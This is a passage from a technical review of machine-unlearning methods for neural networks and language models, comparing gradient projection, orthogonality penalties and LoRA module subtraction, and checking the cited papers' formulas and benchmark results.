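| Original model | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| NegGrad+ (ascent and descent, no projection) | 94.9 | 85.9 |
| GDR-GMA (an earlier method that projects averaged gradients) | 94.8 | 32.5 |
| OrthoGrad, average retain gradient, no LoRA | 64.3 | 29.4 |
| OrthoGrad, separate retain gradients, no LoRA | 96.4 | 26.9 |
| OrthoGrad, separate retain gradients, with LoRA | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad, which adds the retain gradient | 98.5 | 14.0 |

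Separate gradients lowered the average test error by only 2.6 points, but they made results much more consistent across speakers, cutting the standard deviation from 14.1 to 0.6. Restricting training to a LoRA module lowered the error by another 10.5 points. Every variant in the ablation includes some projection, so the ablation does not show how well LoRA and the retain gradient would work without it.

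In a test on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 image classifier had to forget 5,000 random training images, with 10,000 others as the retain set. The aim was to lower accuracy on the forget images from 79.0% to 69.8%, the original model's accuracy on unseen images. OrthoGrad lowered it to 70.0%, but also lowered test accuracy from 69.8% to 67.6%. GDR-GMA lowered forget accuracy slightly too far, to 67.4%, and test accuracy to 67.0%. When the classifier had to forget a whole class, SSD, which weakens the weights most tied to the forget set, kept test accuracy at 69.1%, compared with 67.3% for OrthoGrad.

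### UNO: a penalty on the squared cosine

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, start from an earlier method called gradient surgery, which ascends along the forget gradient after removing its component along the retain gradient. They also try the reverse, descending along the retain gradient after removing its component along the forget gradient:

r̄ = r − (⟨r, a⟩ / ⟨a, a⟩) a

The reversed version protects the forgetting instead of the retained knowledge, because a step along r̄ neither lowers nor raises the loss on the forget set to first order. Since the step doesn't raise that loss, this may also explain why the reversed version forgets slowly. Mandal and Gottwald nevertheless found it more stable than the original.

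Their main method adds an orthogonality penalty to the retain loss:

L_UNO = L_retain + β cos²ϑ

Here ϑ is the angle between the retain and forget gradients, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A projection changes the step taken from the current weights, whereas the penalty moves the weights towards a region where the two gradients are closer to orthogonal. Because the cosine is squared, the penalty discourages helpful and harmful inner products equally. The loss has no term that directly rewards forgetting, and with β = 0 the method is further training on the retain set.

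Because the penalty depends on gradients, its gradient involves second derivatives of the loss. Software can compute the required products without storing the full matrix of second derivatives, but each step takes longer. For the largest model tested, an image generator with 675 million parameters, a step took 1.8 seconds, versus 0.7 seconds for the reversed form of gradient surgery.

UNO usually needed far fewer steps. With UNO, a small handwritten-digit generator stopped producing the digit 1 after 0.055 seconds of training, compared with 1.0 second for reversed surgery. In a face generator, UNO reduced the share of male faces from about 29% to below 2% in 0.53 seconds, while surgery still produced about 4% after 10.8 seconds. The difference was small in the 675-million-parameter model, which had to produce labradors when prompted for golden retrievers. UNO took 6.4 seconds and surgery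 took 7.6. The strongest setting of a concept-erasure method that uses no orthogonality took 2.0 seconds.

For the retriever task, the researchers also measured the cosine between the two gradients. It was about 0.8 before unlearning, which is a strong conflict under their ascent convention and plausible for two similar breeds of dog. The cosine fell during training as golden retrievers disappeared from the output. But it also fell under gradient surgery, which has no penalty, so the lower cosine may partly be a result of forgetting rather than its cause. Within three steps, UNO's penalty was about a hundred times smaller than the retain loss, and the cosine stopped falling. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that efficient unlearning does not require full orthogonality.

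They then tested whether the models had lost the knowledge or just stopped showing it, by training them for 50 steps on 20 forget images. For reference, they gave the same training to a model that had previously seen only the retain set. The UNO model's ability to generate male faces increased 1.36 times as much as the reference model's, and the surgery model's increased 1.33 times as much. For the digit 1, both increases were less than a third of the reference model's. Each figure comes from one run with 128 generated images, and the results show no sign that the penalty made the forgetting more durable than surgery did.

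### LUR: making the gradients agree

Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025), aim for agreement instead of orthogonality. They observe that when the gradients conflict, the retain loss may teach the model again what the forget loss is removing. Their method anticipates this. It first takes a trial step on the retain loss, and then evaluates the forget loss at the weights it has reached:

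θ′ = θ − α r

minimize L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ′)

The second term is low only if the model still fails on the forget data after a retain step, so training directly discourages undoing. A first-order expansion shows what this does to the gradients. With g as the gradient of the negated forget loss,

L_forget(θ′) ≈ L_forget(θ) − α⟨g, r⟩

Minimizing the left side therefore favors a large positive inner product, which in this convention means a forget step also improves performance on the retain set. In the ascent convention of UNO, the same objective pushes the cosine below zero, past the point where UNO's penalty would stop. The effect depends on the trial step size α, and Patel and Qiu got the best results with α = 0.01. Larger values made training unstable, and much smaller ones made the method equivalent to adding the two losses.

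*Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* evaluates its method by how closely the resulting model matches one retrained without the forget set, averaging the differences over four measures. It also includes an ablation that simply adds the two losses. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. All figures are percentages or differences in percentage points.

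| Forget set | Method | Error on forget images | Accuracy on retain images | Average gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data | Retrained model | 5.2 | 100.0 | 0 |
| | Losses added | 1.2 | 99.9 | 3.15 |
| | LUR | 5.5 | 99.2 | 0.89 |
| 50% of the data | Retrained model | 7.8 | 100.0 | 0 |
| | Losses added | 7.3 | 93.8 | 3.51 |
| | LUR | 6.8 | 97.2 | 2.62 |

When the model had to forget 10% of the data, adding the losses left it too accurate on the forget images, which is consistent with the retain term undoing the forgetting. LUR corrected this. At 50%, adding the losses forgot enough, and LUR did better mainly because it did less damage to performance on the retained images. SalUn, an earlier method that trains only selected weights and has no mechanism for handling gradient conflict, outperformed LUR at 50%, with a gap of 2.18.

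Patel and Qiu also plotted the cosine between the forget and retain gradients in one late layer of the network during unlearning. The cosine stayed higher with LUR than with the ordinary joint loss, as their analysis predicts. Other layers may behave differently. LUR also prunes weights, which could contribute to its results.

### GU: projection in the optimizer's geometry

Zhou and colleagues designed GU for language models, as an addition to existing unlearning methods. Its theory starts from the retain-gradient subspace T, which contains every weighted sum of the gradients of individual retain examples. For a small step Δθ, two statements are equivalent:

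- The loss on every retain example stays the same, to first order.
- Δθ is orthogonal to T.

If the step is orthogonal to T, its inner product with each example's gradient is zero, so no example's loss changes. Conversely, if no example's loss changes, the step is orthogonal to each gradient and therefore to every weighted sum of them. The condition has to hold for each example, because keeping the total loss unchanged would only require orthogonality to the sum of the gradients.

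GU also accounts for Adam's rescaling of the gradient, which gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients have recently been small. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the inner product ⟨u, v⟩_H = uᵀHv, where H is a diagonal matrix built from Adam's record of past gradients. They show that, under this inner product, the projected forget gradient decreases the forget loss faster than any other step that is safe for the retain set.

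The choice of H should affect which safe step is fastest but not which steps are safe, because the retain loss changes by rᵀΔθ whatever the optimizer. But the paper's main proposition tests orthogonality with rᵀHΔθ. Suppose r = (1, 1) and H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The step (4, −1) passes the test, since 4 − 4 = 0, yet the retain loss changes at a rate of 4 − 1 = 3. A remark in the appendix replaces r with H⁻¹r, which cancels H and restores the correct condition. The remark also states that both versions allow the same steps, but (4, −1) passes only the first.

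The implementation has a similar gap, because it rescales the gradients, projects them, reverses the rescaling and passes the result to Adam, which rescales it again. If we ignore momentum, Adam turns (4, −1) into (4, −2) in the example, and the retain loss then changes at a rate of 2. So in practice the projection is only approximately safe, even for very small steps.

At each training step, GU does the following:

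1. It computes a retain gradient on a small batch, using the KL divergence between the current model and the original one.
2. At regular intervals, it adds this gradient to a short list of protected directions, if the gradient differs enough from those already listed.
3. It removes from the forget gradient everything that lies along the protected directions.
4. It adds the part of the retain gradient that does lie along them, and Adam takes the step.

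The projection covers only the last few transformer blocks, the final normalization layers and the output layer. If training also changes earlier layers, the forget gradients for those layers are not projected.

The published algorithm also makes an exception that rests on a sign error. It keeps some of the forget gradient along a protected direction when the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs there. Under the paper's own convention, this raises the retain loss, although the stated reason for the exception is that it lowers it. For example, if the forget gradient is −1 along a direction and the retain gradient is +1, a descent step of size η on the forget loss moves the weights by +η and raises the retain loss by η. In the appendix, this component is optional and its size is capped, and according to a remark in the proofs, such a rule may forfeit the guarantee for the retain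 loss.

Zhou and colleagues tested GU with three Llama models on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can more easily reproduce the target text from a partial prompt. It should be low for the authors the model is meant to forget and high for the others. Their headline figures are for SimNPO, an unlearning method that treats the original answers about forgotten authors as undesirable responses. Adding GU improved forgetting by "up to 62%" and retention by up to 31%, but these maxima come from different experiments.

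| Model and share of authors to forget | Forget strength, SimNPO → with GU | Retain strength, SimNPO → with GU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1% | 0.282 → 0.120 (−57%) | 0.634 → 0.626 (−1%) |
| 3 billion parameters, 5% | 0.247 → 0.109 (−56%) | 0.607 → 0.798 (+31%) |
| 8 billion parameters, 1% | 0.310 → 0.118 (−62%) | 0.826 → 0.828 (+0.3%) |

SimNPO is a favourable case, because it leaves much more of the forget set still to be forgotten than most of the other methods compared. GU improved retention in 66 of the 72 combinations of model, forget set and unlearning method. It improved forgetting in 38, made no difference to it in 13 and weakened it in 21. One of those 21 combinations used the smallest model, a 1% forget set and WGA, a method that weights the loss on each token. There, GU raised retain strength from 0.546 to 0.618, but it also raised forget strength from 0.052 to 0.088,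 which means the model forgot less.

The results were also mixed on MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles. Adding GU to SimNPO cut the extraction strength of the forgotten news articles from 0.178 to 0.096, and of the forgotten books from 0.141 to 0.081. But GU worsened forgetting of the news articles for three of the seven methods.

Adding GU to SimNPO lowered accuracy on WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, only from 41.92% to 41.77%. The paper reports this 0.15-percentage-point drop as a 0.36% reduction, which is relative to SimNPO's accuracy. The model scored 44.5% before any unlearning, so SimNPO alone had removed little of this knowledge.

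The trade-off is clearer with WGA on the same benchmark. Without GU, WGA reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 24.6%, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 25.5%. With GU, MMLU accuracy was 55.0% and hazardous accuracy was 38.2%, so the projection preserved the model's general abilities but also most of the hazardous knowledge.

### What projection costs

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting. They reason that the projected step still lowers the forget loss unless the forget gradient lies entirely within the retain-gradient subspace. That is correct, but it does not show how much of the reduction in forget loss remains after projection.

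For one protected direction, the calculation is short. Let c be the cosine between the forget gradient a and the retain gradient r, and let r have length 1. The projected gradient is a⊥ = a − c|a|r. A step of ηa raises the loss on the forget set by η|a|², while a step of ηa⊥ raises it by

η⟨a, a⊥⟩ = η|a|²(1 − c²)

The projection therefore leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the first-order progress. That is 99.75% at a cosine of 0.05, 64% at 0.6, and 36% at the 0.8 that Mandal and Gottwald measured for the two breeds of dog. This fraction doesn't depend on the sign of the cosine, so a projection that removes components of either sign gives up progress even when the forget step would have helped the retain set.

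With several protected directions, c is the cosine between the forget gradient and its closest direction in the protected subspace. Adding unrelated directions barely slows forgetting. For example, OrthoGrad's LoRA module for one image model has about 884,000 weights, so projecting out 32 random directions would remove about 0.004% of the squared length of a random gradient. Projection greatly slows forgetting only if the forget and retain gradients are related, as they may be when the two datasets are similar.

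Shamsian and colleagues also raise the concern that projection could weaken unlearning if the gradients are highly aligned. They plotted the cosine between the gradients while a model was forgetting ImageNet images and found that it was mostly non-zero. They take this as evidence that the gradients are not highly aligned, but a cosine of 0.9 is also non-zero, and at that value projection would leave only 19% of the unlearning progress.

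Smaller steps can still lead to an equally good final result. At a cosine of 0.6, a developer could compensate with about 1.6 times as many steps, or with a higher learning rate, as long as the gradients stayed similar. So the claim that projection does not weaken forgetting is reasonable if it means that forgetting can continue. It is false as a claim about each step whenever the cosine is not zero, and GU's 21 weaker results on TOFU show that the final outcome can suffer too.

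Combining the projected forget step with an ordinary retain step, as OrthoGrad and GU do, has a further drawback. Projecting the forget gradient protects the retain set from the forget step, but it does not stop the retain step from undoing the forgetting. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and equal weight, and c is positive in the ascent convention. The retain step then lowers the forget set's loss by ηc, whether or not the forget gradient was projected. The table gives the first-order forgetting progress as a share of what an unprojected forget step would achieve alone.

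| Cosine | Projected forget step alone | Both steps, no projection | Both steps, forget gradient projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.75% | 95% | 94.75% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 40% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 20% | −44% |

At a cosine of 0.8, the combined step would make the model better at the forget data. The assumption of equal lengths is pessimistic at the start of unlearning, because a model that already fits the retain set has a small retain gradient. But the retain gradient grows as the model is damaged, and the retain update then undoes more of the forgetting. Projecting each gradient away from the other would prevent each update from harming the other's objective, and at a cosine of 0.6 it would leave 64% of the progress on each.

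These formulas make GU's large gains in forgetting with SimNPO harder to explain. A projection cannot increase the first-order progress of a forget step, yet the forget strength fell by more than half, and it fell just as far with one protected direction as with 32. One possible reason is that GU also projects the retain gradient onto the protected directions, which could weaken the retain step so that it undoes less of the forgetting. The ablations vary the optimizer, the inner product, the random seed and the number of directions, but do not isolate this effect. They also do not compare GU with OrthoGrad, which Zhou and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for large language models because it needs a separate gradient for each retain example.

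The retain set is protected only to first order. Zhou and colleagues bound the remaining change at each step by a term proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps would halve the sum of these bounds but not eliminate it.

If the subspace estimated from the retain sample differs from the true one, a first-order error returns and grows with the sine of the angle between the two subspaces. GU may protect almost no directions at first, because the gradient of the KL divergence from the original model is zero until the weights change.

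An experiment with OrthoGrad suggests that the choice of retain data can strongly affect how much test accuracy a model loses. Shamsian and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and made it forget random training images. Test accuracy fell from 82.0% to 73.4% when the retain set was 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images, and from 82.0% to 68.4% when it was ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, even though accuracy on the forget images was about 81% in both cases.

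## September 2025: a direct test of overlap and of forced orthogonality

In September 2025, Xie and colleagues measured how far the output directions of finished forget and retain modules coincide on three tasks. None of the papers on the gradient methods, which act during training, compares the two finished modules. On one task, Xie and colleagues also trained a retain module with an orthogonality penalty. They list the model's scores after every merge, so we can compute how much forgetting each retain module undid.

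### Alternating subtraction and addition

*Reveal and Release* is mainly about where forget data should come from, and overlap is a side issue. Toxic text or private facts may be scarce or legally restricted, and data collected elsewhere may not match what a given model has learned. Xie and colleagues therefore have the model write its own forget set. For two of the tasks, a search algorithm tries many instructions and keeps those that produce responses relevant to the unwanted behaviour and different from those already collected. For coding, this yielded 1,009 distinct programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original dataset.

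The main experiments use LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model should forget | Forget score | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic continuations of online text | Highest toxicity among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | Ordinary language, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| Entity recognition | Finding names of people in a passage | F1 for the "Person" type | F1 for organizations, concepts, locations and dates |
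| Coding | Writing short Python programs (MBPP) | Share of problems solved at the first attempt | Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) |

F1 combines the error rates for missed names and wrongly reported names, and equals 1 when there are no errors. For toxicity, the paper does not name the data used to train the retain module.

Unlearning then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a forget module on the original model and subtract it.
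2. Train a retain module on the altered model and add it.
3. Train a new forget module on the result and subtract that too.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. Xie and colleagues ran one round for toxicity, one for coding and three for entities. They chose the weight of each merge by trial and error, following two rules. A subtraction should either cut the forget score by at least 90% from its level at the start of the round, or lower the forget score more than the retain score. An addition should bring the retain score back to at least 95% of its level at the start of the round. The rule for additions doesn't limit how much the forget score may rise again.

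In a test on coding, a target of 60% instead of 90% led to about the same forgetting and retention, but took more rounds.

### How large the overlap was

For each layer, Xie and colleagues multiplied out the product BA of both modules and took the eight strongest output directions of each, the top left singular vectors. They then computed

score = (1/8) · √(sum of the 64 squared cosines)

This is the root mean square of the 64 cosines between one module's directions and the other's. Two identical sets of directions score only 0.354, not the 1 that the paper gives as the maximum.

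The squared score multiplied by 8 ranges from 0 to 1. It is the share of one module's directions, measured by squared length, that lies inside the other module's subspace.

| Task | Average score | Standard deviation across layers | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.0484 | 0.0230 | 1.9% |
| Entity recognition | 0.0398 | 0.0208 | 1.3% |
| Coding | 0.0397 | 0.0234 | 1.3% |

Squaring each layer's score before averaging would raise the shared parts slightly, to between 1.6% and 2.3%. A score of 0.0484 is 14% of the true maximum, not 5%, but the two modules still write mostly to different directions, so the main finding holds despite the wrong maximum.

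It is harder to say whether they overlap more than unrelated modules would, because the paper does not report the modules' rank or which matrices they adapt. Random directions score about 0.016 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs and about 0.031 in one with 1,024. LLaMA-3-8B's attention layers include both sizes, with 4,096 outputs for queries and 1,024 each for keys and values. If Xie and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, a common choice, chance would average 0.023, and the measured scores would be 1.7 to 2.1 times as high. The scores would be 2.5 to 3.1 times chance if all the adapted matrices had 4,096 outputs, and 1.3 to 1.5 times chance if they all had 1,024.

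The spread of scores across layers also suggests that the overlap is not only chance. For random directions, the standard deviation would be only 0.001 to 0.003 across matrices of the same size, and about 0.008 across an even mix of the two sizes. The reported standard deviations are between 0.021 and 0.023, so the overlap in some layers is probably considerably higher than the average.

In one respect the output side was a good choice. Because A starts at random and B at zero, the default in Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, the first training step changes only B, and the module becomes

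BA = −η G AᵀA

where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η is the step size. Suppose G has one dominant output direction u and one input direction v, so that G = uvᵀ. Two modules that receive this same gradient but start from different random A matrices will both write to u. Their input directions, AᵀAv, are different random mixtures and will be almost orthogonal. The cosine between the full updates is then close to zero even though both modules learned the same thing, whereas a comparison of output directions would detect the match.

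*Mostly Reading* (2026) shows that a low cosine between full updates can be misleading. The study trained a separate LoRA module on each of 150 documents and found an average cosine of 0.0066 across all 11,175 pairs. Two modules with identical gradients and independent starting points would reach only about 0.0018, so a low cosine cannot show that modules learned different content. Distances between the modules still reflected their content. Of a module's six nearest neighbours, 71% came from the same subject area, compared with 16% by chance.

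Xie and colleagues did not compare the forget module with one trained on unrelated data, which would have been a realistic baseline. They also did not say whether the retain modules in this comparison came from the original model or from the model after subtraction. Modules from the model after subtraction may partly serve to repair the damage, so their overlap with the forget module could differ from that of modules from the original model.

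### How much forgetting came back

If low overlap prevented interference, adding the retain module should leave most of the forgetting in place. The table shows the results after the first addition. The undoing share is the fraction of the achieved forgetting that the addition reversed.

| Task | Original score | After subtraction | After addition | Undoing share | Weights (subtract, add) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
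| Toxicity | 0.731 | 0.342 | 0.469 | 33% | 3, 0.3 |
| Entity recognition | 0.537 | 0.247 | 0.478 | 80% | 5, 0.3 |
| Coding | 0.659 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 9% | 4, 1.0 |

Entity recognition and coding have almost the same overlap score, 0.0398 and 0.0397, but their undoing shares are 80% and 9%. Toxicity has the highest overlap score, but its undoing share is between those two. Three tasks are too few to rule out any relationship, but here the overlap score did not predict how much of the forgetting would be undone.

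The toxicity figures come from the "challenging" prompts, which are the most likely to provoke toxic output. On the other prompts, the undoing share was 20%. The paper gives two starting scores for coding, 0.659 and 0.693, but the undoing share is 8% or 9% with either.

The merge weights differ between tasks, so the shares do not compare equally strong retain modules. The result for entities is more striking given these weights, because the retain module that undid 80% of the forgetting had a weight of 0.3, while the one that undid 9% had a weight of 1.0. Xie and colleagues do not report the size of the modules, but if the forget and retain modules were identical, subtracting the module with a weight of 5 and adding it back with a weight of 0.3 would cancel only 6% of the subtraction. The same calculation gives 10% for toxicity and 25% for coding, which is the reverse of the order in which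 forgetting came back.

Direct cancellation could reverse 80% of the change in weights only if the retain module for entities were about 13 times as large as the forget module and pointed in the same direction. The low overlap score makes this very unlikely. Behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights, so a small cancellation could still have a large effect if the model was close to a threshold. But it is more likely that the retain module repaired more general damage.

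The entity results show such damage. The first subtraction lowered F1 for people by 54%, but it also lowered average F1 by 40%, from 0.464 to 0.280, for the four entity types the model should still recognize. Most of what the model lost was probably a general ability to pick out entities and list them in the required format. The retain module recovered 95% of the loss on those four types, but also 80% of the loss on people.

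In the coding experiment, the first subtraction lowered accuracy on word problems from 74.4% to 59.6%. The retain module raised it to 68.2%, recovering 58% of the loss, while only 9% of the coding ability returned. The repair may have been more selective in this experiment because writing a Python program and solving a word problem have less in common than recognizing people and recognizing organizations, which require the same instructions and the same kind of answer. This explanation is only plausible, since the evidence comes from one model and three tasks that differ in many other ways.

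### What later subtractions cost

The entity experiment continued for two more rounds. Each subtraction in the table uses a newly trained forget module, and each addition uses a newly trained retain module.

| Step | Weight | Person F1 | Average F1 on kept types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.537 | 0.464 |
| Subtract | 5 | 0.247 | 0.280 |
| Add | 0.3 | 0.478 | 0.454 |
| Subtract | 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
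| Add | 0.3 | 0.318 | 0.404 |
| Subtract | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Add | 1.0 | 0.321 | 0.513 |
| Subtract | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.493 |

Every addition raises Person F1, and every subtraction lowers F1 on the kept types. The three additions undid 80%, 39% and 57% of the forgetting achieved up to that point, measured against the original model. The first two additions had the same weight, so even within one task the share undone depends heavily on the state of the model.

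The second subtraction lowered F1 on the kept types by 32%, and the third lowered it by 50%. The last subtraction was much more selective, lowering Person F1 by 55% and F1 on the kept types by only 4%. It had the smallest weight in the sequence and followed the strongest addition, but the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

Later subtractions also harmed retained abilities in the other tasks. In coding, the final subtraction reduced MBPP accuracy from 10.6% to 0.3% but also reduced GSM8K accuracy from 68.2% to 65.1%. In the toxicity experiment, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.469 to 0.305 but raised perplexity from 6.87 to 7.55. So interference went in both directions, since the retain modules had also interfered with forgetting.

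The alternation still worked for entities. The final model is much worse than the original at recognizing people and slightly better at recognizing the other entity types. Some of that improvement must be new learning, because the retain module trains directly on those types.

### The comparison with Ext-Sub, and a second model

Because Xie and colleagues found little overlap, they merge their modules by weighted addition and subtraction. They leave out the extra step of Ext-Sub, Hu and colleagues' method, which tries to preserve a general ability shared by the two modules. The table compares the approaches on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The row for the first subtraction shows the results with self-generated data and no retain module.

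| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Person F1 | Kept F1 | Coding | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 | 0.537 | 0.464 | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Plain subtraction, external data | 0.448 | 10.41 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Ext-Sub | 0.445 | 7.86 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 6.6% | 55.3% |
| First subtraction, self-generated data | 0.342 | 7.81 | 0.247 | 0.280 | 5.3% | 59.6% |
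| Full alternating method | 0.305 | 7.55 | 0.143 | 0.493 | 0.3% | 65.1% |

Xie and colleagues call Ext-Sub unstable on all their tasks and blame its assumption that adding two opposing modules reveals what is general in both. Their full method does better than Ext-Sub on nearly every measure. But it also uses different forget data and a different number of merges, and it trains each retain module on an already damaged model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the assumption.

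Much of the advantage on toxicity was already present after the first subtraction, when the model was less toxic than after Ext-Sub and had about the same perplexity. To isolate the effect of the data, Xie and colleagues chose subtraction weights that gave similar forgetting. Self-generated data then gave a perplexity of 7.81, compared with 10.40 for external data, and an average F1 of 0.280 on the kept entity types, compared with 0.228. For entities, however, most of the final gain over Ext-Sub came in the later rounds.

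Compared with plain subtraction using external data, Ext-Sub gave much lower perplexity at the same toxicity, made almost no difference for entities and did worse on coding. An unrelated baseline called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on forget data, reduced coding accuracy only to 20.6% but left accuracy on word problems at 74.6%. The alternating method therefore forgot more than RMU did, but it also lowered accuracy on word problems more.

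Xie and colleagues repeated the unlearning experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer.

| Method on Mistral-7B | Toxicity | Perplexity | Person F1 | Kept F1 | Coding | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.846 | 5.03 | 0.377 | 0.276 | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| Plain subtraction, external data | 0.344 | 132.43 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.5% | 33.7% |
| Ext-Sub | 0.735 | 5.02 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 2.6% | 10.5% |
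| Full alternating method | 0.419 | 5.66 | 0.032 | 0.306 | 0.0% | 44.1% |

Here plain subtraction destroyed the model's language in one task and its entity recognition in another, while the alternating method again combined strong forgetting with good retention. Accuracy on word problems rose above the original level, presumably because the retain module had been trained on GSM8K problems. The replication supports the method, but it includes no overlap scores, intermediate steps or orthogonality penalty, so the evidence on overlap and forced orthogonality still comes from a single model.

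### Forcing the retain module to be orthogonal

Xie and colleagues returned to entity recognition to test whether separating the modules would reduce interference. They trained a forget module on the Person type and subtracted it. They then trained two retain modules on the other four types, one with the ordinary prediction loss and one with that loss plus an orthogonality penalty against the forget module.

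| Model | Person F1 | Average F1 on kept types | Undoing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtraction | 0.052 | 0.411 | |
| Retain module with penalty | 0.237 | 0.482 | 38% |
| Retain module without penalty | 0.213 | 0.499 | 33% |

The shares of forgetting undone are measured from the original model's Person F1 of 0.537. With the penalty, slightly more of the forgetting was undone, and F1 was lower on each of the four kept types. The differences are small, and the paper reports one task without error bars, so the penalty may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

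This experiment started from a much better result than the main experiment on both measures, and the paper does not explain why. A single subtraction left Person F1 at 0.052 and average F1 on the kept types at 0.411, whereas the first subtraction in the main experiment left them at 0.247 and 0.280. Without the penalty, the retain module here undid 33% of the forgetting. The penalty was therefore never tested in the setting where 80% was undone and there was the most to prevent.

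### Which side the penalty acts on

The penalty comes from O-LoRA, a method that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, designed for a different problem. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and should not lose the earlier ones. O-LoRA trains a new module for each task, freezes the old modules and adds a penalty. In the notation used so far, where B writes to the layer's output, the penalty for task t is

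λ · Σ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²

The sum runs over the earlier tasks i, and each term adds up the squared inner products between the old and new output directions. Wang and colleagues assume that an earlier task's gradients lie mostly in the directions of its LoRA module. If so, the old module can be used in place of the gradients, which would be too large to store, and a new module orthogonal to it will leave the old task's loss unchanged to first order.

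The method did well on its original problem. Wang and colleagues trained T5-large, a language model, on four text classification tasks in succession, in three different orders, with a new module for each task. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy at the end from 66.4% to 75.8%. On a series of 15 tasks, it raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%. An orthogonality penalty can protect earlier training in some settings, so its failure in unlearning needs an explanation.

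One possible explanation is that Xie and colleagues may have measured one set of directions and penalized another. Their score compares output directions. Wang and colleagues also penalize output directions, but they write a module as AB instead of BA, so the matrix they penalize is called A. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) restates the penalty with the letters swapped, as BᵢᵀBₜ. In the usual LoRA notation, however, A is the matrix that multiplies the input, so a programmer who applies Wang and colleagues' printed formula to the matrix named A will penalize input directions.

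O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty to the input side in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. Xie and colleagues give no formula for their penalty and say only that it encourages a subspace orthogonal to the forget module's. Their experiment is compatible with either version.

If they penalized output directions, the penalty had little to remove, because on average only 1.3% of the directions were shared to begin with. If they penalized input directions, the overlap score gives no indication of how much there was to remove. In both cases a fully successful penalty would have made the two updates orthogonal as a whole, because their inner product is

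⟨F, R⟩ = trace( (B_FᵀB_R)(A_R A_Fᵀ) )

where the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The expression is zero as soon as either bracket is zero. But only the input-side version would stop the retain module from responding to the same input directions as the forget module.

The penalty also may not have changed the directions at all, because training can lower it without changing them. For example, an old output direction of (1, 0) and a new one of (0.6, 0.8) give a penalty of 0.36. If training halves B and doubles A, the product BA stays the same, but the penalty falls to 0.09. Xie and colleagues report neither the weight of the penalty nor the overlap that remained after training.

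O'Neill and colleagues did check the overlap. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 20 invented facts in sequence, such as the claim that a certain metal melts when cooled. Each fact had its own rank-16 module. The penalty reduced the average overlap between the modules' input directions from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. It did not clearly improve accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts, which averaged 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it over three runs.

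The overlap in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment was near chance from the start. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, so two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.006. The researchers found that the training data mattered far more. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly after the twentieth fact, compared with 46% when they used varied examples.

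### Already orthogonal, or interfering somewhere else?

Xie and colleagues conclude from their experiment that the penalty failed to disentangle the retain module's "representation space" from the forget module's. They also infer that the two modules were already largely orthogonal, which would make the penalty unnecessary.

The second conclusion has some support from continual learning. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained an image classifier on ten tasks in succession and found no significant difference between O-LoRA and ordinary LoRA (p = 0.73). Steele attributes this to the tasks already being well separated. But the smallest angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces was about 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5), and O-LoRA's penalty left it about the same, so the experiment does not test whether a larger angle would have helped.

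Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence that two modules will not affect the same behaviour. *LoRI* (2025), a method for combining LoRA modules with less interference, makes the modules nearly orthogonal just by building them on random projections.

The behaviour of the unlearned models supports the same conclusion. Without a penalty, the retain module undid 33% of the forgetting in the orthogonality experiment and 80% in the main one. If the modules were already orthogonal, orthogonality did not prevent this. The penalty can fairly be called "unnecessary" because it brought no benefit, but it would be wrong to conclude that there was no interference to remove.

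Alternatively, the interference may arise where the penalty does not act. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) analyses what happens to one task when a developer merges in a module trained on another. The first task's output for an input x changes by B₂A₂x, where B₂A₂ is the added module. In unlearning, x would be a forget example and B₂A₂ the retain module. The forget module does not appear in this expression, so keeping the retain module away from the forget module's directions helps only if those directions match the features of the forget data.

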